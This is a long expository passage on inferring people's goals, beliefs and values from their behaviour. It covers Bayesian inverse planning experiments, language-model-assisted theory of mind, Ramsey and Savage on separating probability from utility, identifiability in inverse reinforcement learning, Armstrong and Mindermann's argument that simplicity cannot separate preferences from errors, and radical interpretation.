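If the observer instead thinks people in corridors are much less consistent, and sets β at 0.2, the likelihood ratio for one step to the left falls to e^0.4, or about 1.5, and the probability of coffee is only 0.60. It rises to 0.69 after two steps, and to only 0.83 after all four steps to the coffee machine. Two observers can agree on the goals, the priors and the steps they saw, and still reach different conclusions because they assume different degrees of rationality.

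An observer who has seen many walks with known destinations can choose the value of β that best predicts them. Otherwise the observer has to guess β, and a low value may mean that the colleague is careless or that the colleague has good reasons, unknown to the observer, for the detours.

### Inferring goals in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with up to three marked goals, and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was at that point. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people saw how an alien reached its goal from one or more starting points, and predicted its route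 from a new one.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple heuristic, which assumes that the goal is whatever the alien has just moved towards. These were the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
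| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best planning model, because for most paths the latest movement and the whole path suggest the same goal. The difference came from a few trials in which the wall had a gap. The alien went around the wall, and its latest moves then fit goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The heuristic rated them about equally because it ignores the earlier part of the path.

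The third experiment was about hidden stops. Someone who walks home by an indirect route may be stopping at a shop or just wandering. An observer can explain any path by assuming enough stops, and the successful model avoids this by giving goals with stops a lower prior probability. A stop becomes the better explanation when the detour is long, or when the alien passes through the same spot from several starting points. People's predictions changed in much the same way.

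These correlations are impressive, but no single model explains all three experiments. The model with changing goals did best in the first two, and the model with stops did best in the third, where the paths were designed to suggest stops. The results support inverse planning as a general method more strongly than they support any one account of which goals people consider.

The researchers also chose β to fit the ratings. For the changing-goal model, the best value was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, although both used the same kinds of path. The instructions for the second said that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which the researchers suggest may have led people to expect noisier behaviour. If so, the wording of the instructions changed how much people inferred from similar movements.

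### Adding beliefs and percepts

The maze models assume that the agent knows where everything is, so they work badly when someone looks behind a building, finds nothing of interest and turns back. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to cases like this, with a model that infers together what the agent wants, believes and has seen.

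The main example is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, which may be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. From his office door, the student can see the Korean truck in one spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck is there, and that he had thought one probably was. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he hoped to find something better, and turning back suggests that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he hoped for.

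For a single action, the model combines four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

From right to left, the terms are the prior, what the student would see in a given situation, how that would change his belief, and how he would then act. The action term uses the same noisy rationality as before, except that the student weighs the value of each meal and the chance of finding it against the effort of walking.

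Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, and vice versa. Suppose, using invented figures, that looking behind the building takes the student six extra steps. If he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the Mexican truck is there, and would value it at ten steps more than the Korean one, the expected gain is eight steps and the walk is worthwhile. The expected gain is the same if he thinks the chance is only 0.4 but would value the Mexican truck at twenty steps more. An observer who sees only this walk has to rely on the prior to judge whether the student was confident the truck was there or very keen to eat at it.

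Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in each scenario. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model assumed that the student already knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When it assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked, they were 0.75 and 0.10. A fourth model, which calculated the ratings directly from the student's movements without representing his mind, reached only 0.62 for desires but nearly matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77. Baker and colleagues reply that its belief predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. That is a reasonable criticism, but the case for the full model still depends more on the desire ratings than on the belief ratings.

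The desire ratings contain less evidence than 73 scenarios might suggest. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns". After the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation (0.07) with the remaining differences in desire ratings. The model's success with desires therefore comes mostly from predicting how ratings differ between the seven types.

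A second experiment reversed the task. Participants knew which of three food carts the agent preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work out their locations from the agent's search. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement-based model, which needed 48 fitted weights. People can evidently learn from someone's behaviour about things that only that person can see.

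### Whether the inferences are correct

In all these studies, the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted people's ratings. The aliens and the student had no minds, so there were no real mental states to check against. A high correlation is good evidence that people infer mental states roughly as the model does. It is much weaker evidence that people or the model would be right about a real person, because both could share the same mistaken assumption and still agree.

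Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, say that probabilistic social reasoning lacks a "ground-truth" answer, and they score their system by how closely it matches human ratings. This is sensible when the agent is a drawing, which has no goal of its own. But when an agent does have a goal, researchers can check how often the observer identifies it and whether goals given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time.

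The treasure-hunt experiment in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* comes closer to such a check. Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people to play a game in which they could search for a hidden object themselves or, for a small penalty, watch a computer-controlled player who knew where it was. Wrong inferences would lose them points. An inverse-planning model of when to watch correlated with people's behaviour at 0.83. People needed about 38 steps on average to finish, close to the model's 37, while a strategy of watching until the other player reached something took 46. People's inferences were therefore good enough to be useful, although the player they watched planned efficiently, as inverse planning assumes.

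Part of a path can be useful evidence of where someone is going without being enough to identify the destination, even when the observer's assumptions are nearly right. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers who chose among 24 destinations and took roughly the shortest route. An inverse planner with a suitable movement rule and a record of each walker's earlier visits identified the right destination 35 per cent of the time after half the walk, 68 per cent after nine-tenths of it, and 93 per cent at the end. Random guessing would have been right about 4 per cent of the time.

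False beliefs were harder to recover. Some walkers wrongly believed that certain places were closed, and Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to detect this from other walks by the same walker. It classified 76 per cent of the beliefs correctly, but most of these were true beliefs that a place was open. On the false beliefs, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 33 per cent. The main sign that a walker thinks a café is closed is that they don't go there, which could have many other causes.

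### Inferring values from choices

The same method can be used to infer what people value. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) propose a *Utility Bayesian Model* of how people learn whether somebody is generous, selfish or spiteful. One person repeatedly chooses between two ways of paying themselves and another player, and an observer predicts the choices. In the model, the observer has a probability distribution over the weights that the chooser puts on each person's payoff, instead of a list of goals.

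Suppose the chooser can have 4 points and give the other player 1, or have 3 and give the other player 5, and picks the second, more generous option. The chooser gives their own points a weight of 1, and the observer wants to infer the weight they give the other player's points. If that weight is 0, the generous option is worth one unit less to the chooser than the alternative, and the noisy choice rule (with β = 1) gives it a probability of 0.27. If the weight is 0.5, the generous option is worth one unit more and has a probability of 0.73. The choice is therefore 2.7 times more probable under the higher weight, so the observer raises the probability they assign to that weight relative to the lower one. A choice between two identical options would not change the observer's estimate.

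Stanley and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose values they had set. After 24 rounds, the observer's estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89. The correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent players, and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic. This shows that the method works when players follow the formula the observer uses.

They then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four programmed characters with fixed values, one of whom always preferred to lose points. The Utility Bayesian Model predicted people's answers better than models that ignored either past or new evidence. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types. One of those models started with the actual mix of characters in the experiment, and it predicted people's answers very badly. People seem to have judged the characters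 by degree rather than by type, without knowing in advance how common each type was.

In a further experiment, 73 people took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. They correctly expected others to be mostly self-interested. But they expected people to dislike being behind more than being ahead, while the choices suggested the opposite. Here people's inferences follow Bayes' rule quite well but start from a mistaken prior, at least if the researchers' formula for people's values is right.

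### Using language models to supply the parts

Inverse planning needs a list of hypotheses and the probability of each action under each hypothesis. Researchers have usually written these by hand, which is practical for a maze but not for an ordinary conversation. Since at least 2024, several groups have used large language models to supply some of these parts and Bayes' rule to combine the results.

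Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this on a version of the food-truck problem. An agent walks past a Chinese restaurant to a room where it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then returns and eats Chinese food. The language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes and estimated how likely each action was under each one. The method combining GPT-4o with inverse planning gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the best explanation, that the agent prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent left anyway, the combined method reduced the probability to 0.3 per cent.

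*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used language models only for the action probabilities. The researchers trained a small model on simulated household activities and used it to adjust the estimates of a much larger one. The system correctly answered 81.3 per cent of questions about the goals and beliefs of simulated people looking for things in an apartment, compared with 93.0 per cent for human participants. These questions have right answers because the simulation determines what each person wants and believes.

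In the system that Ying and colleagues scored against human ratings, the language model instead translates a description of the situation into a small formal model of the rules and the agent's possible beliefs and goals. A separate program then does the inverse planning. The system matched human judgements more closely than larger models that worked without this program, including OpenAI's o3. It also did better than a version in which the language model wrote the same formal model but then estimated the answer itself, so the explicit Bayesian calculation helped.

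A robotics paper, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), applies the idea to a person and a robot building something together that they see from different sides. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do, then judges how well the prediction fits what the person did.

The language models in the three 2025 studies are now old, so the comparisons don't show that current models still need a separate Bayesian step. The step also lets people inspect the hypotheses and probabilities to see why the system reached its answer. But the language model still estimates those probabilities, and if it misjudges how a tired or frightened person would act, Bayes' rule will carry that mistake into the conclusion.

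### Errors in the forward model

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so leaving out the right one can make a wrong one look nearly certain. Suppose a meeting room beside the coffee machine was initially as likely a destination as the other two. After two steps to the left (with β = 1), the coffee machine and the meeting room should each have a probability of about 0.50. An observer who forgot the meeting room would give the coffee machine 0.98, and nothing in the colleague's behaviour would reveal the mistake.

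Stanley and colleagues warn that if a formula for a person's values has no separate term for altruism, concern for others will show up as dislike of inequality. Many experiments make this hard to notice because they ask people to divide a fixed sum. Someone who keeps 6 points and gives 4, instead of keeping 8 and giving 2, both helps the other player and reduces the gap. To tell the motives apart, a researcher needs choices in which they conflict. For example, if the chooser gets 3 points either way, raising the other player from 3 points to 5 helps that player but creates a gap.

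An observer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. If a locked door blocks the right-hand side of the corridor and the only way to the printer is left and around the building, the colleague will step left whatever the goal. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the probability of coffee should stay at 0.5, but an observer who doesn't know about the door will raise it to 0.88. The gap in the maze wall affected people's ratings in a similar way, since a path around the wall was evidence against goal B only if the alien could have gone through the gap. The inference actually depends on which routes the agent believes are open, so a colleague who wrongly thinks the door is locked will mislead the observer just as badly.

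Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random and assumes that larger ones are rarer, but real mistakes often have a pattern. In the maze experiments, the model with one fixed goal could not represent a change of mind or a stop along the way. It could explain detours only as noise, and it fitted people's ratings best with a low β of 0.5. The food-truck study avoided part of the problem by leaving out five of its 78 scenarios, in which the student's path was not consistent with rational behaviour. Its correlations therefore don't show how people interpret such behaviour.

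When an agent keeps making the same mistake, repeated observation makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the colleague wants the printer every morning but always sets off to the left out of habit, and the observer can see only the first step. With β = 1, the observer is 98 per cent sure of coffee after two mornings. Lowering β to 0.2 only delays this until the tenth morning, because at any β above zero each step to the left is evidence for coffee. To correct the error, the observer would have to include the habit in the forward model. But a colleague who wants coffee and walks straight to it takes the same first step as one who wants the printer and habitually sets off the wrong way. There are proofs that behaviour cannot reveal what an agent wants without some assumption about how the agent plans.

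## Checking whether behaviour could settle the answer

If a colleague always sets off to the left, and the coffee machine and the printer are both that way, watching one complete walk might show which one they want, but watching only their first steps for a year would not. Before collecting more data, it is worth asking whether any amount of that kind of data could answer the question.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that more of the same data may not help. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but call for different actions. Any procedure that chooses an action from the records is equally likely to choose a given action in either world, so its probabilities of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1. In at least one of the worlds, then, it fails at least half the time, however long the records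 are. A reliable statement of preference, an experiment, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds would make it possible to decide between them.

### Beliefs and desires in a bet

Someone's choice to take a bet, like the hungry student's walk, can be explained by different combinations of belief and desire. In the standard theory, the value of a bet to someone is the probability they give to winning times the *utility* of the prize, a number for how much they want it. Suppose a bet wins someone a prize if it rains, and they value the bet exactly as much as a biscuit with a utility of 1. They might give rain a probability of 0.5 and the prize a utility of 2, or rain a probability of 0.25 and the prize a utility of 4. Both products are 1, so if only the product affects their choices, offering them the same bet a thousand times will not show which explanation is right.

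In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. It starts with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose the person prefers coffee to tea, but does not mind whether they get coffee on heads and tea on tails or the other way round. They must then think heads and tails equally probable, however much they value each drink. The coin can now be used to measure the utility of a prize. Suppose a biscuit has a utility of 1, nothing has a utility of 0, and the person values "the prize if it rains, nothing otherwise" at one biscuit. If they also value "the prize on heads, nothing on tails" at one biscuit, the prize has a utility of 2, and their probability for rain is 0.5. If they value the coin bet at two biscuits, the utility is 4 and the probability 0.25. The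 method adds the assumption that they care about heads only for what it brings them.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential general version in 1954. He proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities and one set of utilities represent them, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utilities. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Savage was the first to recover beliefs and tastes together from preferences over uncertain options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on choices that vary at random, uses a similar method. Utilities are inferred from choices between options that give the same outcome whatever happens, and beliefs are then inferred from comparisons with mixtures of the best and worst outcomes.

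Savage's result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, different combinations of beliefs and values can again explain the same choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. They may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value money equally in both cases, or they may give rain a probability of 0.25 and value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because they will need a taxi. Since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1, both explanations predict the same choice for every bet on the weather.

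The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar problem with Savage in 1971. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation would rather bet on her survival than on a coin, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because the money would mean little to him without her. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) cites their exchange and separates beliefs from the value of money by also asking the decision-maker to rank probability distributions over the outcomes themselves. This works, but it replaces an assumption with a new kind of data, and people may find such rankings hard to give.

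Someone's beliefs are easier to infer if the observer already knows what that person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites work on professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could estimate from the direction of serves how the players thought each serve affected their chances.

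Perfectly consistent choices can make beliefs harder to recover. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people guessed which of two cages a sample had come from. Someone who always picks the more probable cage makes the same choice whether they think its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so many beliefs fit their choices. If their choices are somewhat noisy and the researcher knows the form of the noise, how often they pick each cage shows how confident they are.

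Even an identifiable quantity can be hard to estimate. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision-makers with known beliefs and utilities and fitted a model to their choices. The model recovered how reliably they chose the best option, and 45 of 50 intervals contained the true value, matching their 90 per cent level. The fit gave little information about beliefs or utilities separately, because a change in one could almost offset a change in the other. Adding choices with stated odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, much as Ramsey's coin does, but it narrowed the intervals for utility by less than 1 per cent when the total number of choices was held equal.

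### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the *reward function* from behaviour. This function describes what an agent wants by giving a numerical value to each action in each situation. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and economists had studied a closely related one since the 1980s. Researchers in both fields try to estimate the reward because past behaviour may be a poor guide to what an agent will do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data couldn't show how a lower tax would affect buyers. Economists estimated buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used them to calculate what buyers would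 do under a lower one.

Ng and Russell noticed that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The most extreme is the function that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two parts. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only how the rewards are written down. Adding 5 to every reward, or counting in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so an observer can ignore the difference. They also put the zero reward in this category, since no experiment can exclude it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards that differ in more than how they are written happen to produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer has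 seen.

In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Observing the agent in a second maze can reveal that y is rewarding. Its behaviour in a third maze, where it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

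If the observer can design any environment, a few experiments are enough to estimate how much the agent values each place. Amin and Singh first offer the agent choices between pairs of places, halving the number of candidates for the best place each time, and find the worst in the same way. They then let the agent choose between staying in each remaining place and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. With 100 places, seven experiments would find the best, seven the worst, and seven more would locate all the others on the scale between them to within 1 per cent. The method is close to Ramsey's use of the coin, and it works only if the agent plans optimally in every environment.

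### When a wrong reward matters

A colleague presses the left-hand button on the coffee machine every morning. They may value the coffee, or they may value pressing that button. If the button always produces coffee, both explanations predict the same behaviour. But if an engineer swaps the coffee and soup buttons, a colleague who wants coffee will press the right-hand button, while one who values pressing the left-hand button will keep pressing it even though it now produces soup.

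The general formula for rewards that are equivalent in this way is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (average of h over the situations that action a leads to) − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and δ is the *discount factor*, which is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The function h can give any number to each situation. In the example, h is 1 for having coffee and 0 otherwise, which moves the reward from the coffee to the press of the button. Whatever the agent gains by entering a situation, it loses on leaving, so its best plan stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports a theorem that the choice of h is the only ambiguity left under the standard model of noisy choice, if the discount factor and the workings of the environment are known.

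Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is harmless under the usual models of behaviour if people use the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it, but this guarantee does not extend to a new environment. Rawat and Rust show that a perfect fit proves little. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's probability fits the behaviour exactly, but this reward mixes what the agent wants now with what it expects later.

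Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that a reader gets zero reward from giving up on a serial. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the rewards it infers are wrong. Observing the agent in a second environment is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an agent's behaviour in two environments that work differently enough identifies its reward up to a constant.

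Errors in the assumed forward model are a separate danger. Skalse and Abate find that even mild mistakes about the discount factor, or about how actions change the world, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 1 unit now and a larger reward 200 steps later. The later reward must be worth about 7.5 units to them, but an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will conclude that it is worth about 57.

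Some mistakes do less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the aim of a task, but acts in every environment as if following some reward close to the true reward. The inferred reward then does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would. If the observer is wrong only about how randomly the demonstrator acts, the inferred reward is off by a constant factor. These results are reassuring about small, stable mistakes, but they do not cover someone who plans badly in one situation and well in the next.

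### Planners and rewards

Amin and Singh's experiments assume an optimal agent, and most other methods assume a noisily rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so any remaining uncertainty about p and R cannot come from a lack of data.

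"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the behaviour whatever reward function it is given meets the condition. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

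Five pairs that fit a colleague who drinks coffee every morning show the range:

| Planner | Reward function | What the colleague is like |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with some biases | Values coffee | The ordinary reading |
| Does what the sensible planner would do for the opposite reward | Values avoiding coffee | Hates coffee and gets everything backwards |
| Produces this behaviour for any reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
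| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the colleague does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly this and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the colleague does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The sign-reversed pair in the second row exists for every person, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

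More data cannot change the relative probability of any two of these pairs, because each predicts the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, about the same paper, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the angels, but the difference between the pairs matters to someone who wants to help the colleague, because they call for different help. A comment under the post describes a person who would prefer to drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it. An observer with a different theory of error could conclude that people really want heroin, and that not taking it is their mistake.

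### The regret bound

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do because of this ignorance. The *regret* of a plan is how much worse it does than the best possible plan, measured by the person's true reward. For any plan the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any plan under any reward function.

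An example shows why. Suppose the best plan scores 10 and the worst scores 0 under the reward function that allows the largest possible regret. A helper's plan that scores 7 then has a regret of 3. If the true reward is the exact opposite, every score changes sign, so the best available score is 0, the helper gets −7, and the regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever plan the helper picks, so one of them must be at least 5.

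This theorem concerns the worst case over every conceivable reward, including the possibility that people want the reverse of everything they seem to want. A helper with some reason to think that possibility unlikely can expect to do much better. One reviewer at NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and that the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

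### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A simplicity prior then halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of length.

Suppose the shortest program for the colleague's behaviour is 1,000 bits long, and that simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, take at most 50 bits. Any pair that fits generates the behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward, so no such pair is shorter than 950 bits. A degenerate pair needs only the program for the behaviour and a simple wrapper, at most 1,050 bits in total, so it is within 100 bits of the shortest possible pair. The ordinary reading also has to separate what the colleague wants from where, and by how much,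 they go wrong. If the ordinary reading takes 1,500 bits in total, a simplicity prior makes the degenerate pair at least 2⁴⁵⁰ times more probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible and the sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the original. But which languages count as reasonable is a matter of judgement. Somebody could invent a language in which the ordinary reading is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long, and there is no agreed way to exclude such languages.

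The claim that the ordinary reading is much more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples of how detailed human error is. Irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of a person would have to include such differences. They also point out that people have tried and failed for centuries to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. The same NIPS reviewer at first found the complexity assumption unjustified, but accepted it after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation.

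The conjecture is plausible, and the sign-reversed pair does not depend on it. But two pairs that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less probable than the original, which most people would call a good reason to ignore it. In a language that describes agents by what they avoid, the original pair might have the longer description instead. So simplicity may still favour the right sign, but only because of the language chosen.

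Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if running time is counted as well as length, and that requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would allow mixtures of the degenerate pairs. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a mistake, that do not come from observing behaviour.

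Looking inside the agent may provide some of the information that behaviour cannot. In another of their examples, Alice calls in a game of poker. She may want to win Bob's money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his manner, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

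### Radical interpretation

A similar problem arises in the study of meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle it either, because the linguist can keep either translation by changing how they translate "the same". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation* and held that there was no further fact about which manual was right.

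Donald Davidson, in essays of the 1970s, treated meaning and belief as two unknowns, where a change in one can be offset by a change in the other. He took Ramsey's treatment of probability and utility as a model. In one of his examples, a friend watches a ketch, a type of sailing boat, go past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the things around them. This fixes most of the beliefs, so the interpreter can work out what the words mean and then identify the occasional mistake.

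In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis set the broader task of working out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's version of charity requires the man's beliefs to be the ones that someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to have, whether or not they are true, and it puts a similar condition on his desires. A further principle requires his actions to make sense given both. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that these constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions, it would show only that some constraints were missing.

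Charity plays the same role as a normative assumption. It rules out the interpretation that the colleague hates coffee and gets everything backwards, because it assumes that people mostly do what serves their desires. But an interpreter who is too charitable will explain a real mistake as an unusual wish, for example by deciding that a colleague with a bad sense of direction must like the long way round. Quine's claim that there is "no further fact" is much stronger than anything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. They show that behaviour does not single out a reward, and someone who thinks that brains contain real goals can accept all their theorems.

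### How far assumptions can go

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the objection that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If someone puts salt in their coffee from an unmarked jar, witnesses will think they wanted sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn by observation. They also cite evidence that the agreement has limits. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

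Agreement alone does not show that a shared assumption is correct. But the witnesses are human, like the person with the salt, and have made similar mistakes themselves, so their assumption is much better than an arbitrary one. The person's grimace and the remark "I thought that was sugar" also support it, although both are further pieces of behaviour, and a strange enough planner would fit them too.

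Another reply is to include biases in the model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with several imperfections, including planning only a short way ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning the link between reward and behaviour from cases where the researcher already knows the reward. Both are sensible but depend on assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann would call normative. The first assumes a list of possible biases, and the second assumes that new agents err in the same way as the agents whose rewards were known.

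Some biases leave no sign in behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among gambling machines and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user remembers every win correctly but remembers one loss in five as a win. A machine that pays out half the time then seems to pay out 60 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). An unbiased user with a machine that really pays out 60 per cent of the time would behave exactly the same way. In simulations, programs trained to tell the two kinds of user apart were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. An observer who also saw the winnings could tell them apart.

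Biechy and colleagues show that experiments can expose a different bias, in which people discount losses more heavily the more confident they are. If the observer makes a machine lose every time, an unbiased user soon gives it up, but a biased one keeps playing. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart reliably. The method can fail for the simpler memory bias, and nobody has shown whether passive observation could identify the confidence-dependent one. Biechy and colleagues also say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that observers should never fabricate outcomes.

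A model that includes biases can still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the inferred reward is then well defined but may not be the agent's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, adds that the inferred reward can also reflect the effects of beliefs or constraints that the model omits.

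In practice, a decision may not require a complete answer. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. In the bet on rain, suppose the observer knows only that the person's probability for rain is between 0.25 and 0.5. The utility of the prize is then between 2 and 4. The observer can predict that the person would swap something with a utility of 1.5 for the prize, but cannot predict whether they would swap something with a utility of 3.

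Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some predictions about new conditions, but not all, hold for every reward that fits the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation when the agent could hold any set of beliefs consistent with its past behaviour.

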